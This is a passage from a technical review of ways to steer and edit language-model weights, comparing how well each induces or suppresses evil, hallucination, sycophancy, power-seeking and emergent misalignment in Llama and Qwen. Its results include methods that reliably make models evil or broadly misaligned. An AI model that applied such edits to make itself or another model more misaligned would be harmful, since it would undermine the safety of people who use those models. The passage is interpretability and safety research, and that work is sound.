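No weight update of this kind can change the output at −1, and steering always multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so only combining the two gives −2 and 2. In the experiments, training the weight update and steering together outperformed training either one alone by up to 3.8%.

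### Training-Free Task Vectors

Perin and colleagues convert a steering vector into a rank-one weight edit, which they call a Training-Free Task Vector. Unlike the task vectors discussed so far, it is computed without fine-tuned weights. They run the model on the same filtered answers they used for contrastive weight steering, without training on them. At each layer they edit, they compute a steering vector $s$ in the usual way and divide it by its length to get $\bar s$.

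The matrix $W$ that they edit is the attention output projection. It writes the result of attention into the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. Its singular value decomposition is

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The matrix responds to the input direction $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$ and sends the result along the output direction $u_i$. Perin and colleagues keep the input directions and strengths, but replace every output direction with $\bar s$:

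$$\Delta W = \bar s\,q^\top, \qquad q = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu\cdot v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

The edited matrix is $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. The signs depend on the mean input $\mu$, estimated from the same answers, and make every component of $\mu$ push the output toward the trait so that none cancel each other.

A small example shows the calculation. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

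The input directions are the two axes, with strengths 3 and 1. The vector $s$ has length 5, so $\bar s = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first entry of $\mu$ is positive and the second negative, so $q = (3, -1)$, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.8&-0.6\\2.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

With a coefficient of 0.1, the edit has these effects:

| Input | Original output | Change from the edit |
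|---|---|---|
| (1, −2), the mean input | (3, −2) | (0.30, 0.40) |
| (2, −4) | (6, −4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | (−0.06, −0.08) |

Activation steering would add the same vector in every row. The weight edit adds nothing in the third row and pushes slightly away from the trait in the last.

### Three properties of the update

Perin and colleagues prove three properties of this construction. The first is that $\Delta W$ has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) as $W$. In the example, the squared entries of each matrix sum to 10. A coefficient of 0.04 therefore always means an edit 4% as large as the original matrix, whatever the layer or model.

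This seems to help in practice. The chosen coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.05 for both Llama and Qwen, whereas with contrastive weight steering Qwen needed coefficients about three times as large as Llama's. But the search stopped at 0.05, and two of the six chosen values were at that limit, so larger values might have worked better in those cases.

A 4% edit is a larger change than it sounds because all of it lies in one direction. Llama's attention output projection is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If all its singular values were equal, each would be 1/64 of the Frobenius norm, and a rank-one edit with 4% of that norm would have a singular value 2.6 times as large. Real singular values are unequal, so the largest may exceed the edit's, but the first-order equivalence may well not hold for a change of this size.

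The second property concerns direction. The edit moves the output for the mean input toward the trait:

$$\Delta W\,\mu = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\,|\mu\cdot v_i|\Big)\,\bar s$$

The sum can't be negative, and it is zero only if $W\mu = 0$. This holds only on average, so individual inputs can still move the other way.

The third property is linearity. If two traits have the same mean input, they have the same $q$, and

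$$\beta\,\bar s_1 q^\top + \gamma\,\bar s_2 q^\top = (\beta\,\bar s_1 + \gamma\,\bar s_2)\,q^\top$$

Adding two weight edits is then the same as adding the steering vectors and converting the sum. In practice each trait has its own mean input, estimated from its own answers, so the two edits have different $q$ vectors and the equation is only approximate. A small change in the mean input can change $q$ abruptly, because $q$ depends on $\mu$ only through the signs of $\mu\cdot v_i$. In the example, changing the mean input from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) changes $q$ from (3, 1) to (3, −1). Perin and colleagues note that using one mean input for every trait would make the equation exact.

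Even then, it would not guarantee that trait scores add up, because it would describe only the matrices. Whether the scores add up has to be tested, and in the reported tests the combined edits mostly suppressed each trait about as well as the single edits did.

These properties don't single out the formula. The simpler choice

$$q = \|W\|_F\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}$$

has all three and pushes the mean input harder than any other $q$ of the same length, by 7.1 instead of 5 in the example. It also needs no singular value decomposition. Perin and colleagues' version may work better on inputs that differ from the mean, since it uses every direction to which the matrix responds, but they don't compare the two.

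In Llama, editing MLP output matrices gave weaker control of the traits and reduced coherence more than editing attention did, and editing both was not consistently better than editing attention alone. Edits to the middle layers affected the traits most, followed by edits to the last few layers, but these edits also reduced coherence most. MMLU accuracy fell most after edits to early layers. For the main tests in Llama, Perin and colleagues edited layers 14 to 19 for evil and sycophancy and layers 13 to 29 for hallucination, based on earlier research into which layers control each trait.

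### Steer2Edit and individual components

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides a steering vector's effect among individual attention heads and MLP neurons, because steering affects a whole layer when only a few of its parts may produce the behavior. An attention head collects information from other positions in the text and writes it into the residual stream through its own output matrix. An MLP neuron writes to the residual stream through a single column of $W_d$.

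Let $W_i$ be the output matrix of one component and $\hat v$ the steering vector for its layer, scaled to length 1. The component's contribution to the trait on an input $h$ is $\hat v^\top W_i h$. Each edit has rank one:

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top\hat v}{\|W_i^\top\hat v\|}$$

The output direction has to be $\hat v$ if the edit is to leave everything at right angles to the steering vector unchanged. Sun, Yan and colleagues chose the input direction so that the edit is strongest on the inputs where the component already contributes most. Substituting $\hat k_i$ gives

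$$W_i + \Delta W_i = W_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{\|W_i^\top\hat v\|}\,\hat v\hat v^\top W_i$$

The edit therefore multiplies the component's existing contribution along $\hat v$ by a constant and changes nothing else. Perin and colleagues' edit, in contrast, can add output along the steering vector to a matrix that had none.

To set the strength $\lambda_i$, Steer2Edit computes the cosine $g_i$ between the steering vector and the component's output for its mean input. A positive value means that the component usually pushes toward the trait, and a negative value means that it pushes away. Maximizing the total alignment while penalizing large edits and edits to many components gives

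$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\kappa,\;0)}{\rho(1-\kappa)}$$

The setting $\rho$ limits the overall size of the edit, and $\kappa$ determines how many components it leaves alone. To increase evil in Llama, Perin and colleagues used $\rho = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.3$ for MLP neurons, which implies a cutoff of 0.21:

| Cosine with the steering vector | Edit strength |
|---|---|
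| 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.40 | −0.39 |

The neuron in the last row works against the trait, so the edit weakens it. Reversing the steering vector reverses every edit.

Sun, Yan and colleagues found that their best configurations for refusing jailbreaks and preferring truthful answers made the largest edits to a small number of attention heads, while those for shortening a model's written reasoning edited MLP neurons across many layers. They conclude that different component types encode different behaviors.

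This is plausible, but the cosine measures only whether a component's output points along the steering vector. A head that determines whether the model refuses and one that only passes on that result could have the same cosine. The search also set separate budgets for heads and neurons, so part of the pattern may reflect which budgets worked best. Removing the edited heads one at a time would be a more direct test.

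### Sycophancy in the leading direction of one matrix

A steering vector still requires examples of the trait. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026), avoids even these by choosing the edit from the weights alone. The study covers eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each layer, Noël computes a signal-to-noise ratio from the singular values of an MLP matrix, and uses it to pick the layer to edit. The edit then shrinks or enlarges the matrix's dominant singular directions. For a single direction, such an edit has the form

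$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

where a negative $\alpha$ compresses the direction and a positive one amplifies it. Unlike the edit by Perin and colleagues, this one introduces no new output direction.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* reports that compressing the dominant directions of one matrix steadily reduced sycophancy in ten of the eleven models, by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the same directions raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. General damage to a model might also reduce sycophancy, but it is a less likely explanation if the same directions can both increase and decrease the behavior.

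The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this from the singular values, which suggested that the behavior was spread over many directions. The prediction is impressive, but one failure is little evidence for a rule that sorts models into localized, weakly localized and distributed types.

The ratio also limits the size of the edit to $|\alpha| \ll 1/\text{SNR}$, so the edit must be small when a matrix has a very prominent leading direction. Stronger compression damaged other abilities nonlinearly. In one small Gemma 4 model, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but Noël claims both benefits only for that model.

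### The limits of a forced-choice test

Noël measured sycophancy by having models choose between fixed answers. With two options, a model that has lost the ability to answer will choose the sycophantic one about half the time. Damage to the model could therefore lower a high rate of sycophancy and raise a low one, which matches the experiment's results. Damage can't explain a drop of 77 points, which leaves a rate of at most 23%, but it could explain a drop of 31 points or a rise of 18. Testing a random edit of the same size would help to rule out damage.

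A drop can also look misleadingly large if the test counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 55% on every two-choice question, and an edit lowers this to 45%. The measured rate then falls from 100% to 0%, although the probability has changed by only 10 percentage points.

The test may also reward disagreement. An edit that made a model contradict every user would lower the sycophancy rate as much as one that made it more truthful. To tell the two apart, a test needs questions on which the user is right. This distinction is particularly important because *Belief Without Justification* interprets the results as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance.

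Even a good forced-choice test covers only part of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise lie along different directions in a model's activations, so a model could stop endorsing false beliefs and still praise bad poems.

The location of sycophancy is also in dispute. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gives the strongest control over it. These heads attend more to the user's expressions of doubt. The study tested whether a model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees, which may depend on different parts of the network than agreeing with an opinion stated at the start. Both accounts could be right even about the same behavior, since attention heads could detect the user's disagreement and a later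 MLP could turn it into a changed answer. A successful edit shows one place where the behavior can be changed, but there may be others.

### Edits written by another language model

Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could repair small networks after reading their weights as text. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude could run Qwen3.5-0.8B on up to 50 batches of practice problems and then edit that model's weights without gradient training. The edits raised accuracy on a math test from 6.7% to 58.1%, mostly by stopping the model from repeating its reasoning until it ran out of space.

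The edits worked by rescaling the final layer, which makes the model's word choice more random, and by changing the probabilities of "Wait" and of the marker that ends its reasoning. Kundu found that the rescaling alone raised accuracy to between 20.9% and 22.1%. A similar control would be useful for trait edits, since a change in randomness or answer length could also affect a judge's scores.

Claude recognized a behavioral trait in these experiments but did not edit one. Given the weights of two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model, one honest and one sycophantic, it identified the sycophantic version in all six attempts. These covered only three pairs of models, with two attempts each, so luck could explain the result. If Claude always gave the same answer for a given pair, guessing would produce a perfect score one time in eight.

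## Weight edits and activation steering compared on the same traits

Researchers can build a steering vector and a weight edit from the same example answers, then compare how strongly each changes a trait and how much it damages the model. Perin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They applied activation steering, ordinary task vectors, contrastive weight steering and their own Training-Free Task Vectors to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tried to induce, suppress and combine evil, hallucination and sycophancy.

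### Inducing a trait

Each trait score is an average over 200 answers, with settings chosen to keep coherence at or above the usual minimum of 70. Steering acted at a single layer, 16 in Llama and 20 in Qwen. Each cell below gives the trait score, then percent accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Training-free vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
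| Llama, evil | 0.0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 14.1 / 67.3 / 75.8 | 95.6 / 65.2 / 60.0 | 90.7 / 67.8 / 74.5 | 63.3 / 68.3 / 76.4 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 61.5 / 67.4 / 73.1 | 94.5 / 65.8 / 76.4 | 99.1 / 63.3 / 36.1 | 98.6 / 68.1 / 73.4 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 63.9 / 67.3 / 75.4 | 89.6 / 65.9 / 76.0 | 87.1 / 67.9 / 77.4 | 94.6 / 68.2 / 74.5 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 8.6 / 71.8 / 78.3 | 74.5 / 71.8 / 74.3 | 65.6 / 71.8 / 76.7 | 62.0 / 71.8 / 79.5 |
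| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 71.9 / 71.6 | 74.0 / 71.5 / 79.5 | 100.0 / 71.4 / 63.8 | 99.8 / 70.7 / 74.2 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 90.5 / 71.6 / 75.7 | 60.1 / 71.6 / 78.2 | 91.0 / 71.7 / 63.8 | 89.8 / 71.8 / 77.5 |

On Llama, activation steering was the weakest of the four methods on every trait. It raised evil to only 14, compared with 96 for a task vector and 91 for contrastive weight steering. On Qwen, the ranking depended on the trait. Activation steering again produced almost no evil, but it beat the task vector on hallucination and on sycophancy, where it scored 90 compared with 60 for the task vector.

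Some of the smaller gaps are within the noise. The task vector's hallucination score on Qwen had a standard deviation of 23.9 across the 20 questions, or a standard error of about 5 points. The three sycophancy scores near 90 on Qwen are therefore tied, but the gaps on evil are far too large to be noise.

Contrastive weight steering matched or beat activation steering in every comparison, but it reduced arithmetic accuracy the most. GSM8K accuracy fell to 36.1% with hallucination on Llama and to 63.8% with two traits on Qwen. Activation steering never lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 7 points, and the training-free vectors never lowered it by more than 5. MMLU accuracy again showed little of this damage, falling by at most 5 points in any of these tests.

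### Suppressing a trait

To suppress a trait, Perin and colleagues multiplied each chosen edit by −1 and tested the model under system prompts that asked for the trait. This gave 1,000 answers per setting. Lower trait scores are better here:

| Model and trait | No edit | Steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Training-free vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
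| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Steering was again the weakest method on Llama, but on Qwen it did about as well as the task vector. A steering vector that fails to induce a trait may still be useful for suppressing it. Adding the evil vector to Qwen raised the evil score only to 8.6, yet subtracting it removed four-fifths of the evil that the system prompts had elicited.

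Contrastive weight steering removed nearly all of the evil and hallucinating behavior, but in two cases it severely damaged arithmetic. Subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama cut GSM8K accuracy from 77.10% to 0.30%. Subtracting the evil vector from Qwen cut GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 15.7%, even though the judge rated that model's answers 86.6 for coherence and its MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point.

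The edited models may still be able to calculate. When Perin and colleagues subtracted Qwen's hallucination vector along with the evil one, GSM8K accuracy rose from 15.7% to 54.2%. A second edit is unlikely to restore a lost ability, but it could make the model give its final answers in the expected form again. On Llama, training against hallucination probably teaches the model to say that it doesn't know, and a large edit of this kind might make it decline to solve arithmetic problems. MMLU wouldn't detect either change, since the usual version only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Reading a few of the failed GSM8K answers would show whether the models can still calculate.

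*Steer2Edit*, which Perin and colleagues also tested, gave the clearest example of a meaningless trait score. Reversing its hallucination edit left Qwen with a coherence of 0.09 out of 100 and an MMLU accuracy no better than guessing, so the judge was rating incoherent text when it gave a hallucination score of 34.3.

### Combining edits

To suppress several traits at once, they added up the single-trait edits without reducing the coefficients. These are the results for all three traits together:

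| Model and method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama, task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6% | 32.9% |
| Llama, contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama, training-free vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen, steering | 1.2 | 29.2 | 3.3 | 70.6% | 6.2% |
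| Qwen, task vectors | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen, contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, training-free vectors | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 69.7% | 69.6% |

Applying three steering vectors together suppressed each trait more than applying one. The vectors all act at the same layer, so they probably add up to a larger shift away from all three traits. The combination also did more damage, and Qwen's GSM8K accuracy fell to 6.2% while its MMLU accuracy barely changed.

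On Llama, task vectors interfered with each other. The hallucination vector alone lowered the hallucination score to 26.0, but adding the evil and sycophancy vectors raised it to 44.7. With contrastive weight steering, Llama's GSM8K accuracy was below 2% for every combination that included the hallucination vector, but 76.9% for the evil and sycophancy vectors together. The hallucination vector caused this collapse, and combining vectors had little to do with it.

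The training-free vectors did best overall, but part of their success on Llama came with a loss of coherence. Sycophancy fell from 14.6 with one edit to 1.9 with three, while coherence on the same prompts fell from 90.2 to 61.1, below the minimum of 70 that Perin and colleagues had required when they chose the edits.

### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Perin and colleagues compared their own method with others but did not tune them all equally. They applied the training-free vectors to between 6 and 17 layers, depending on the model and trait, and activation steering to one layer. They tried five coefficients for each of these two methods and eleven for contrastive weight steering, but they describe no search for the task vectors.

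The missing coefficient search probably lowered the task vectors' scores on Qwen. Their hallucination answers had a coherence of 92.7, far above the minimum, so a larger coefficient could have raised the trait score while keeping coherence acceptable. Personality vectors had stronger effects at coefficients above 1, and these task vectors might have too. Steering's score of 90 against the task vector's 60 is therefore weak evidence that steering is the better way to make Qwen sycophantic.

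Steering may also have had more to give. For sycophancy on Llama, the selected coefficient was 1.2, the highest one tried.

Suppression needs its own tuning, because a model may tolerate a change in one direction better than an equal change in the other. Reversing the sign without searching for a new coefficient could make activation steering look too weak and contrastive weight steering look too destructive. A smaller coefficient might have suppressed most of Llama's hallucination and preserved its arithmetic. The 0.30% result therefore shows that this edit was far too strong in reverse, but it is weak evidence of how well contrastive weight steering can work at its best.

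All the contrastive figures also come from a reimplementation, whose early stopping and LoRA settings may have left unwanted changes in the vectors. A method can do worse when developers of a competing method test it. Sun, Yan and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. In tests by Perin and colleagues, Steer2Edit induced more of the trait than steering in only four of six settings and lost between 4 and 8 points on MMLU. The tasks were different, so both reports could be accurate.

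*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) provides an independent check on the steering baseline, using the same evaluation framework, two models and three traits. Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the coefficient that gave a coherence of 80 and interpolated the trait score at that point. Standard one-layer steering averaged 49.8 on Llama and 74.8 on Qwen, compared with 46.5 and 62.7 in the results of Perin and colleagues. The Llama baseline therefore looks sound. The Qwen baseline looks somewhat low, perhaps because Perin and colleagues tried coefficients only in steps of 0.5.

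### Steering and editing at the same layer

Perin and colleagues applied both methods at only layer 16 of Llama, over a range of coefficients, to test whether the number of layers explained the weight edits' advantage. They tried steering at the output of the whole layer and at the output of its attention module, where the weight edit acts. The weight edit still gave a better trade-off between trait score and MMLU accuracy than either. They conclude that the advantage comes from changing the weights.

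The control shows that editing more layers can't be the whole explanation. But it covers only Llama and the paper's own kind of weight edit, the result is given as a graph without numbers, and it relies on MMLU, which missed most of the damage elsewhere. It also doesn't show which property of a weight edit helps.

One likely explanation is that the strength of a weight edit's effect varies with the input, while steering applies the same strength everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a system prompt asking for a trait also acts unevenly, changing the activations strongly at some words of the answer and hardly at all at others.

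They built this into steering by learning when to push:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it to the activation $h$. They trained all three to reproduce the activations that a trait-inducing prompt causes. They also trained fixed vectors for the same purpose. Average trait scores at a coherence of 80 were:

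| Steering method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 99.2 | 96.8 |

At one layer, letting the strength vary added 10 to 12 points without changing the weights. This supports the idea that varying strength helps the weight edits, though nobody has tested it on the edits.

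Trained fixed vectors at every layer also did better than any weight edit. Perin and colleagues' best average for a weight edit was 93.2 on Llama, from task vectors, and 85.5 on Qwen, from contrastive weight steering. Comparisons between papers are rough, and Heyman and Vandeputte didn't run MMLU or GSM8K on these models, so their vectors could be harming capabilities that the paper didn't measure. Still, the results count against a general claim that weight edits control traits better than steering does.

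### Training both kinds of change in the same way

Task vectors and contrastive vectors come from training, while the usual steering vector is just a difference of averages. Comparing them mixes the effect of training with the effect of changing weights instead of activations. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separated the two by training every kind of change on the same data at the same layer. They tested a classification task on psychopathic tendencies and open questions about seeking power, which a judge scored from 0 to 4. The table gives results for ordinary supervised training:

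| Change at one layer | Gemma 2 9B, psychopathy | Gemma 2 9B, power-seeking | Qwen 2.5 7B, psychopathy | Qwen 2.5 7B, power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.87 | 50% | 2.24 |
| Trained weight change | 100% | 3.50 | 97% | 3.53 |
| Trained LoRA update | 100% | 3.41 | 99% | 3.05 |
| Trained steering vector | 97% | 3.30 | 97% | 3.58 |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 53% | 2.95 | 55% | 3.17 |

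The trained steering vector did about as well as the trained weight changes, with far fewer trained parameters. The mean-difference vector did slightly worse on power-seeking and had almost no effect on psychopathy. Much of steering's failure on evil may therefore be due to using an untrained vector, but this can't explain all of it, because the training-free weight edits also start from mean differences and still raised the evil score to 63 on Llama.

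Xu and colleagues also measured the side effects of stronger control. For each question, they took one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. They defined preference as the log-odds between the two answers, and utility as the log-odds of giving either one. As the coefficient grew, preference rose linearly and then leveled off, while utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined from there. The curves had similar shapes for weight changes, LoRA updates and steering vectors, so none of the three avoids the trade-off. This definition of utility is narrow, because a model that gave a good answer in different words would also score lower.

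### Misalignment from a direction in the activations

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a case in which changing the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct induced more misalignment than fine-tuning had. Nadaf had the model read the same response after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and found that the directions largely overlapped across domains.

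Adding this shared component to the activations of the original model produced broad misalignment on questions unrelated to the four domains. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. A model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time.

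This is a strong result for steering, but it doesn't show that steering is stronger than a weight edit aimed at the same trait. The model was fine-tuned only on narrow bad advice, so its broad misalignment was a side effect, whereas the task vectors for evil came from training on evil answers. Nadaf also varied the strength of the injection but not the scale of the fine-tuned weight change, which might have produced more misalignment at a coefficient above 1. The experiment does show that steering can make a Qwen model badly misaligned, which was in doubt after the score of 8.6 for evil.

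The method may have worked so much better because it acted at three layers instead of one, because its vectors came from identical text and so couldn't pick up the vocabulary of evil answers, or both. Testing each feature separately would be easy.

Nadaf had less success intervening on weights than on activations. Removing the shared component from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Stopping the weights from changing along the same directions made no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned instead of 26.7%. Edits after fine-tuning failed too. One subtracted the persona component from the weight change caused by fine-tuning, but this component was only 0.3% of the change. Another stopped certain matrices from writing along the persona directions, but an injection of the same strength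 as before was still enough to bring back the misaligned tendency.

These failed edits work differently from the training-free edits, which suppressed evil almost completely by changing the output of some matrices, so the results may not conflict. Nadaf removed the matrices' existing output along certain directions, which other parts of the network could still supply. A reversed training-free edit adds output in the opposite direction. Nadaf also notes that the edited weight directions overlapped with the direction of misalignment only about as much as random ones would. The study therefore rules out one simple way of turning an activation direction into a weight edit, in one model. It has no bearing on subtracting a vector from a model trained to show the trait.

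### Which traits steering can change

All these comparisons cover only a few traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts for each. They steered at layer 15 with mean-difference vectors and compared the results with simply telling the model what to be. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
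|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Their results fit that conclusion, but the model presumably knows who Marie Curie was, so the problem would be retrieving that knowledge. They also steered at only one layer, and steering knowledge about a person might work better at another.

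Steering damaged the quality of responses far more than prompting did. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steering reduced relevance to the question to 44.0. Steering's coherence average covers all 50 behaviors, but it is well below the minimum of 70 that Perin and colleagues used. If that minimum were applied, steering's advantage of two or three points on personality and misalignment would probably disappear.

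As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate value, and then fell as the answers degraded. Using more example answers allowed a larger coefficient before this happened. How much the positive and negative examples differed was almost uncorrelated with steering success (−0.05 across the 50 behaviors).

Within the misalignment category, hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy responded best, while psychopathic behavior scored lower with steering than with prompting. This matches the other studies, in which mean-difference vectors produced hallucination, sycophancy and power-seeking but very little evil or psychopathy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) may explain why. It reports that a behavior such as evil can be an ordinary persona direction in one model and part of a safety-related policy in another, where the standard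 contrast between prompts doesn't recover it. If so, a low score for steering toward evil partly reflects how a model was trained to refuse, and the methods could rank differently on that trait in another model.

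## How far the edits generalize

Most trait scores reported for weight edits come from testing the model the edit was made for, immediately after the edit, on short answers to a few dozen questions. In use, the model gets other kinds of questions, its other traits matter too, and it may be trained further. Developers may also want to reuse a vector on another model. An edit can generalize well in one of these respects and badly in another, so each needs its own evidence.

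### New questions and answer formats

Perin and colleagues tried their training-free vectors on existing multiple-choice tests. This is a demanding check because the strength of such an edit depends on how closely the input resembles the example answers used to build it.

They tested the evil edit on Moral Stories, which concerns moral judgment, and the hallucination edit on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA has two scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model's most probable option is true, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to true options. For sycophancy, they used three sets of questions in which the user has a known opinion about language research, philosophy or politics. A higher sycophancy score means more agreement with the user.

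| Test | Llama, vector added | Llama, unedited | Llama, vector subtracted | Qwen, vector added | Qwen, unedited | Qwen, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 45.7 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 52.8 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| Sycophancy, language research | 97.9 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
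| Sycophancy, philosophy | 94.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Sycophancy, politics | 82.7 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 80.3 |

In Llama, 11 of the 12 changes went in the intended direction, and in Qwen, 10 of 12 did. All three exceptions involved political opinions. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the pattern, since it would usually push a score the same way whether one adds or subtracts the vector.

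Most of the changes are only a few points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so an accuracy of 37.6% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Llama's MC1 changes of −2.6 and +1.6 points could be mostly noise, although using the same questions before and after the edit reduces that noise. Qwen's drop from 48.0% to 28.3% is much too large to be mostly noise.

Scores on these tests aren't comparable to the trait scores, which the same vectors changed by 60 points or more, so the smaller changes here don't mean the edits lost most of their strength. The trait scores come from a judge that rates how strongly a written answer shows a trait, while these tests measure the probabilities of fixed options. For example, the judge gave unedited Llama a sycophancy score of 3.6 out of 100, yet the same model agreed with the user on 95.3% of the questions about language research.

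A score that high also has little room to rise. Adding the vector raised agreement only from 95.25% to 97.88%, but that cut disagreement by more than half. Each story in Moral Stories comes with a moral and an immoral action. If the test asked for a choice between them, Llama's 50.1% is about what guessing would give. Llama can presumably tell right from wrong, so the score probably depends heavily on wording. A drop to 45.7% means Llama more often gave the immoral action the higher probability, but it doesn't measure how much more evil the model became.

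The results for subtraction are more worrying. Subtracting the sycophancy vector from Llama cut its trait score under hostile prompts from 92.1 to 14.6, but Llama still sided with the user on 92.1% of the language research questions and 88.2% of the philosophy questions. The edit largely stopped the model from flattering users when instructed to, but left most of its ordinary tendency to agree with them. Perin and colleagues ran these tests only on the training-free vectors, so contrastive weight steering could do better or worse.

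### Effects on other traits

Perin and colleagues also checked what happened to the other two traits when they subtracted the vector for one. As before, system prompts asked for the trait being scored:

| Vector subtracted | Llama, evil | Llama, hallucination | Llama, sycophancy | Qwen, evil | Qwen, hallucination | Qwen, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 |
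| Evil | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 | 0.2 | 69.8 | 37.5 |
| Hallucination | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Sycophancy | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 3.1 |

Every subtraction lowered all three traits. Subtracting the hallucination vector had the largest side effects, and in Qwen it removed evil slightly more completely than subtracting the evil vector did. Subtracting the evil vector, however, barely reduced hallucination in either model.

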